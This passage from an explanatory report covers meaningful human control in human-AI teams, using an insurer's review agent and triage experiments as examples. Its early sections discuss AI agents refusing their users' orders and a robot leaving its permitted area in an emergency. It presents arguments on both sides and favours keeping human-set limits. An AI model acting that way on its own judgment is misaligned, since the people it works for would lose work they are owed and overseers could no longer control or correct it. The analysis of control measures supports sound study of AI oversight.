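These were customers judging imaginary companies, and an employee whose order the machine blocks may feel differently. The customers' trust could also be misplaced. The software gets no bonus, but the person who configures it may, and could set it to ignore missing notes. The companies in the studies gained approval without evidence that their conduct had improved. An insurer that wants better conduct should let someone outside the business, such as a regulator, see the agent's rules and every change to them.

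### Who has the last word

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It also requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Why and How Robots Should Say No*, consider it critical that robots can reject orders that violate norms. Mirsky wants machines that sometimes override their users.

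Both positions can lead to the same result in the case of the manager's order. Suppose the insurer's rules require complete summaries. If the agent follows them and tells the manager it has not done what she asked, it has failed a task but has not taken control of anything. She can still write the summary herself, switch the agent off, or ask someone with the authority to change the rule. Mirsky also wants designers to keep ultimate control, and points out that the machine disobeys its user, not its developers. Similarly, the guide dog refuses because its trainers taught it to.

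Preventing harm can conflict with keeping a machine within the limits that people set for it. In one of Mirsky's examples, a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area during a fire to carry explosives to safety. A robot designed to put human control first would presumably stay inside and call for help, and people could die if nobody answers. But a robot allowed to leave during a fire might also leave because of a faulty sensor or a faked alarm. Mirsky acknowledges that people could exploit a capacity to disobey, and suggests a second layer of safeguards around it.

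Designers can prevent many of these conflicts by approving exceptions in advance. For example, the robot's rules could allow it to leave if two independent sensors detect a fire, as long as a supervisor can halt it. Such exceptions don't cover emergencies nobody foresaw. In those cases the stronger argument is for keeping the limits, at least until people can check a machine's judgment much better than they can now.

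The problem is harder when the people who write the rules also give the wrongful order. If the insurer's directors decide that summaries should never mention care at night, an agent that only enforces company rules has no grounds to object. An agent with its own moral standards might refuse, but those standards would come from its developer, which the patients didn't choose either. A law requiring that reviewers see the complete file would be better. The agent could then refuse such an order from anyone. The directors could still shut the agent down, but they would then have to find a person willing to remove the note.

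## Testing whether a team design improves conduct

Suppose the insurer has two designs for deciding when to stop paying for nursing-home care. In the first, the program advises and a reviewer decides every case. In the second, the program decides routine cases alone and refers any case in which the patient might not be safe at home to the reviewer. Both seem reasonable on paper, and the reviewers will probably prefer one, but the insurer still doesn't know which would result in fewer frail people going home to an empty flat.

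### What to measure

The insurer first has to define "better". *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) proposes three useful measures for checking whether people have meaningful control over a machine. The table adds harm and fairness, which matter most to the patients.

| Measure | What the insurer would do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control | Ask reviewers how much influence they had over the decisions | People can feel in control of a system that ignores them |
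| Compliance with ethical guidelines | Have experts check decisions against written rules | A team can comply by luck, and rules don't cover every case |
| Agreement with the person's own values | Compare decisions with what each reviewer said should count | A short questionnaire may not capture what people value |
| Harm and fairness in outcomes | Count wrongful refusals and injuries for each group of patients | Outcomes take months to appear and depend partly on luck |

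A design can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, reviewers might feel in control and follow every rule while patients without a relative to phone the insurer lose their payments sooner than other patients.

### Felt control and actual control

Felt control is the easiest of the four to measure, but it is weak evidence of whether the person can change anything. In two studies of social media feeds, *The illusion of control* found that people were more satisfied with their feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. Satisfaction isn't quite the same as a feeling of control, but a reviewer with a "reconsider" button that does nothing might still feel in control.

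Counting how often people intervene doesn't show whether a team design improves conduct. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people steered more when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person, although the AI acted about as often as a human teammate. The extra steering was associated with worse team performance. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) describes seven participants who sent their machine teammate so many commands that they neglected their own aircraft. Others gave it none, and the level of control had no significant effect on the team's score.

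A more direct test is to change what the person wants and see whether the result changes. The insurer could have reviewers reverse the decisions in some test cases, then check whether the payments continue.

### Seven health professionals

In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues had seven Dutch health professionals decide who should get care in a simulated pandemic. Four had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. Each patient could go to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, but there were too few beds. Patients got sicker while they waited for a decision.

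Each professional first handled 16 invented patients alone, then 16 more under each of three designs:

- under advice, the machine showed survival chances and recommended a level of care, and the person decided
- under shared allocation, the machine proposed which patients each of them should handle, and the person could change the split
- under pre-instructed autonomy, the machine decided every case using values the person had stated beforehand, and the person could only watch

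A simple score combined the person's stated values with the severity of the patient's symptoms. Mild, average and severe symptoms counted as 1, 2 and 3 points. The patient's age, profession, gender and family situation could each add or subtract 0.25 points, depending on the person's answers. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 for the ward. A patient with average symptoms therefore qualified for intensive care only if the characteristics that added points outnumbered those that subtracted them by at least two.

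Five of the seven participants ranked advice first, mainly because it left every decision to them. Six liked autonomy least, and the seventh would have accepted it only with the power to overrule the machine. Under shared allocation, five said they struggled to keep an overview. If the machine gave away the last intensive-care bed, they could do less for their own patients, so they felt they had to watch its decisions as well. They felt slightly less responsible for the patients than under advice (4.16 compared with 4.58 out of 5), and least responsible under autonomy.

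The professionals in the study felt most in control when the machine gave them advice, and they said this control was adequate. Yet when the advice differed from their own judgement, many took this as a sign to change their decision. They assumed the advice reflected what doctors usually decide, and one remarked that all those other doctors probably knew best. The advice actually came from the choices of ten non-experts, so those who changed their minds for this reason relied on a false assumption.

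Under autonomy, the opposite happened. The machine applied the values that participants had given it, but none of them experienced this as control.

Everyone worked through the designs in the same order, from the most direct control to the least, so some of the dislike of autonomy may reflect tiredness or annoyance at losing control they had just had. The study relied on interviews and didn't count how many decisions followed the guidelines. It was exploratory, and interviewing seven experts is a good way to find faults in a design before spending money on a larger test.

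### Twenty-one lay participants

The larger test took place in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to 21 people with no medical background. Participants again handled 16 patients in each condition, with three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited places at home. They all worked alone first, then used the three designs in random order.

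An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years of experience had judged beforehand which decisions would comply with the guidelines for each of the 64 patients. A simple model of health determined which patients survived. In the table, p is the probability of differences at least as large as those shown if the conditions had no effect. Results with p below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| Measure | Test across the four conditions | Pattern |
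|---|---|---|
| Felt control | χ²(3) = 6.17, not significant | No detectable difference |
| Contentment with decisions | χ²(3) = 3.74, not significant | No detectable difference |
| Moral load | χ²(3) = 9.44, p < 0.05 | Lowest under autonomy |
| Guideline compliance | F(3, 60) = 18.79, p < 0.05 | Highest under shared allocation, then advice; lowest alone |
| Agreement with own values | F(3, 18) = 2.49, p = 0.09 | Close to zero in every condition |
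| Patients surviving | F(3, 18) = 33.7, p < 0.01 | Highest under advice and shared allocation |

Moral load is the effort people put into moral considerations, which participants rated through statements such as having to make choices they would be reluctant to make in real life. It was lower when the machine decided alone than when people worked alone (Z = −2.48), with advice (Z = −2.86) or with shared allocation (Z = −2.91). An overworked doctor might welcome the lower load, but a hospital that treated it as a sign of success would have picked the wrong design. When the machine decided alone, compliance was lower than with the other two machine designs, and several participants told the experimenter that they felt less involved.

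Participants complied with the guidelines in only 54 per cent of decisions overall. They often could not comply, because no beds were left for patients who should have had one. The nurse also judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that some participants sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone sicker. That counted as a violation, though it may have helped the patients as a group. The study can't show how often participants did this or whether it helped.

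The study scored each decision from −1 to +1 for agreement with the participant's personal values. The averages were −0.02 when participants worked alone, 0.12 with machine advice, −0.22 with shared allocation and −0.14 when the machine acted autonomously, even though the machine used the participant's stated values in the last two conditions. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the low scores on their questionnaire, which asked bluntly whether, for example, married people with children should have priority. The scoring may also be at fault. If a participant favoured married patients, sending one home counted as going against that value, apparently even if the patient was only mildly ill and would have gone home anyway. A better measure would present pairs of equally ill patients and check whether the team's choices match the participant's.

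### What 21 people can show

According to the paper's abstract, participants "were able to exercise more control" with advice or shared allocation. This describes their compliance with the guidelines better than their sense of control, which did not differ significantly between designs. But that result corresponds to a p of about 0.10, with usable answers from 19 people, so it doesn't show that the designs felt the same.

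An experiment in which 21 people try every design has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two designs only if that difference is fairly large, about 0.64 standard deviations of the change in people's scores from one design to the other. The study can therefore detect big effects, such as the gap in compliance between shared allocation and autonomy (t(20) = 8.37), but would often miss moderate ones.

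Participants always worked alone first, which causes a different problem that a larger sample would not solve. They were new to the task in the solo round and had practised by the time they used the machine, so some of the improvement with advice and shared allocation could come from practice. The comparison among the three machine designs is fairer because their order was random. The researchers could have separated the effect of practice from the machine's help by including the solo round in the random order or repeating it at the end.

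The participants were also only acting in the role of doctors. Trained staff might have better control, or they might defer to the machine as readily as the professionals in the earlier study did.

### A score that takes the lowest component

Separate measures make it hard to rank designs, so some researchers combine them into one score. In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) made an early attempt to quantify meaningful human control for automated vehicles. Verhagen and colleagues later proposed an adapted version of the cascade method for evaluating firefighting teams.

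The cascade rates several aspects of a person's control on a six-point scale, taken here as 0 to 5. After the first step, each result is the lower of the new score and the previous result. The table applies the cascade to an insurance reviewer who understands her duty but needs an absent manager's signature to reverse a decision.

| Step | Scores | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| How much control do the reviewer and the program exert? Take the higher | 3 and 4 | 4 |
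| How involved is the reviewer? | 4 | 4 |
| How well can she understand the program, and how well can she act on it? Take the lower | 3 and 1 | 1 |
| How well does she understand her moral responsibility? | 5 | 1 |

Her final score is 1, although her component scores (4, 4, 3, 1 and 5) average 3.4. The low score seems right, because her understanding is of little use to a patient if she can't act on it.

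An average score can hide a serious weakness in one component. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a weighted average of how well a state can understand, predict and override a weapon, how much time it has to intervene, and how well it can audit the weapon afterwards. Time has an illustrative weight of 0.10, so a weapon with perfect scores on everything else would get 0.90 out of 1 even if nobody had time to stop it. The paper sets its pass mark so that any weapon below it breaks at least one of two requirements of the laws of war, but that doesn't guarantee that a weapon above the mark meets both.

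Using the lowest component rating as the score has its own drawbacks. The insurer could double the reviewer's training without changing her score until it also dealt with the signature. Errors in the ratings also push the score down. If all five components are really at 4, but each rating is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 5, the lowest rating will be 3 about 87 per cent of the time.

Verhagen and colleagues discussed the cascade with five experts, who all wanted to see the separate scores as well as the final one. Suppose an overloaded operator has running results of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one has 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator scores lower but may have only one problem, such as too many messages from the robot, while the inexperienced one may be weak in several areas. The experts also rejected a pass mark and preferred that designers aim for the highest score they can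 reach.

Tests can replace some ratings. Verhagen and colleagues suggest pausing a simulation at random moments and asking the operator what is happening and what the robot will do next. The insurer should also rate the manager who sets the targets, because one person rarely has sole control. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe control as something several people exercise over a long period, partly before the machine starts work.

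Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the team behaves well, because people who are fully in control can still decide badly. The cascade is best for finding out why a design fails, after other measures have shown that it fails.

### Comparing the team with each member alone

Reviewers may make fewer mistakes with the program than without it, but the program might make even fewer on its own, so the insurer can't judge the team by the first comparison alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

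On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this happens.

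| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. A comparison only with people working alone would miss this, and would make the AI look more useful for reviews, where accuracy rose by 14 points, than for birds, where it rose by 9. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

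Those studies mostly used older kinds of AI, but newer systems show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The estimate for the second comparison comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The estimated benefit over people alone may be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments reported larger benefits.

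Few of these tasks were moral decisions, so the insurer can't use the averages to choose a design. Even if the program does better alone, the insurer may still need human reviewers, because the law may require a person to decide, or patients may be owed someone who can answer for the decision. But the insurer should know how many more errors the team makes. If the program alone would wrongly refuse 10 patients in every 1,000 and the team wrongly refuses 14, the insurer has to justify the four extra refusals or change how its reviewers work.

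Testing the machine alone isn't enough. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that such a test measures something different from a test of the team. A highly accurate program could still make its reviewers careless.

The triage experiment with lay participants offers some hope that a team can do better than either the person or the machine alone. Compliance was higher when people and the machine divided the patients between them than in the autonomy condition, which came close to testing the machine alone. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Neither finding proves that dividing the work caused the improvement, but both give the insurer a reason to include its second design in the test.

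### Planting cases with known answers

To compare designs, the insurer needs to know which decisions were wrong. It can mix seeded cases, which are invented or altered cases with a known right answer, in with the ordinary ones. One file might contain a note that the patient can't get out of bed alone and a program summary that leaves this out. Another might contain a wrong date of birth that changes the program's estimate. A panel of clinicians should judge every file independently, and the insurer should keep only the files they agree on.

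Some seeded cases must be sound decisions that the team should leave alone. Otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score. Verhagen and colleagues' experts thought unnecessary interventions mattered little for judging control. But such interventions do matter for conduct, because reviewers can reverse more sound decisions than faulty ones.

In the second design, the insurer has to add the seeded cases before the program sorts the files. If the insurer gives them straight to the reviewers, the test will miss every case that the program wrongly keeps.

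Suppose one team design catches 30 of 40 seeded violations (75 per cent) and another catches 34 (85 per cent). The Wilson method, a standard way to allow for chance in a proportion, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 60 to 86 per cent for the first design and about 71 to 93 per cent for the second. A difference this large between the designs could easily be due to chance.

With 225 catches out of 300, the interval would narrow to about 70 to 80 per cent. The next table shows how many seeded violations each design needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

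| True catch rates of the two designs | Seeded violations needed per design |
|---|---|
| 75% and 95% | about 50 |
| 75% and 90% | about 100 |
| 75% and 85% | about 250 |
| 75% and 80% | about 1,100 |

These numbers are right only if every case is independent, but one careless reviewer can miss many. If a tenth of the variation in catches comes from differences between reviewers, the insurer must multiply the required number of cases by 1 + 0.1 × (cases per reviewer − 1). To tell a catch rate of 75 per cent from one of 85 per cent, it would then need 34 reviewers per design if each gets 25 seeded violations, or 850 cases. With five violations each, it would need 70 reviewers but only 350 cases. For the same reason, the 336 triage decisions in each condition of the experiment with lay participants provide much less information than decisions from 336 separate people would.

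Violations should also be rare, or reviewers will start looking for them. If one file in 50 contains a seeded violation, 350 violations require 17,500 files. Seventy reviewers who each handle 25 files a day would finish them in ten working days. An insurer with 20 reviewers can't do this for two designs at once. It could have each reviewer use both designs in random order, or accept that it will detect only large differences.

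### Before and after launch

The insurer can put these pieces together in the following order:

1. Before collecting any data, write down what counts as a wrongful refusal, which groups of patients to compare, and which results would stop the launch.
2. Have reviewers reverse test cases and confirm that the payments continue.
3. Give the same seeded cases to the program alone, to reviewers alone and to each team design, assigning reviewers at random.
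4. Ask reviewers why they missed the violations they missed. Someone who had no time needs fewer cases, while someone who didn't see the problem may need training or a clearer display.
5. Run a pilot with real patients, in which chance determines which teams use which design.
6. Repeat the seeded cases after six months, and whenever the program changes.

The pilot matters because it tests the design on reviewers who have targets, colleagues and a queue of files, whereas nobody in the triage simulations could hurt a real patient or get into trouble with a manager. The pilot should randomise whole teams instead of single cases, because reviewers who switch designs between cases will carry habits from one to the other. Some teams should keep the old arrangement, so that the insurer doesn't credit the new design with a fall in refusals that would have happened anyway. Until the results are in,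 a second clinician should check each refusal before it takes effect, but only after the team has recorded its decision.

Real outcomes include hospital admissions, injuries at home and successful appeals, counted separately for groups such as people who live alone. Appeals are a weak measure by themselves because few patients make them. Serious injuries are rare, so a short pilot may detect only a very large increase in them. Seeded cases give results much sooner, but they can't replace these outcomes.

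Repeating the test matters because early results may not last. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their 2026 results don't establish how collaboration affects learning or skills over time. Between tests, the insurer can check its records for changes in how reviewers use the program. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts conversations into five levels, from the AI handling a task alone to a person being involved throughout. If the share of a reviewer's conversations at the first level doubled, the insurer should find out why, even if she still feels in control. The insurer can't tell from these records whether a decision was right, because they only show who did the work.

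Staff should know that the insurer plants cases, but not which ones, and managers should not use individual results for discipline. Somebody has to remove each planted file before it triggers a letter or a payment. The insurer also needs new, equally difficult cases for every round, because reviewers will remember the old ones. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 85 to 75 per cent, it needs at least 250 planted violations in each round, so it should prepare the first two sets together.
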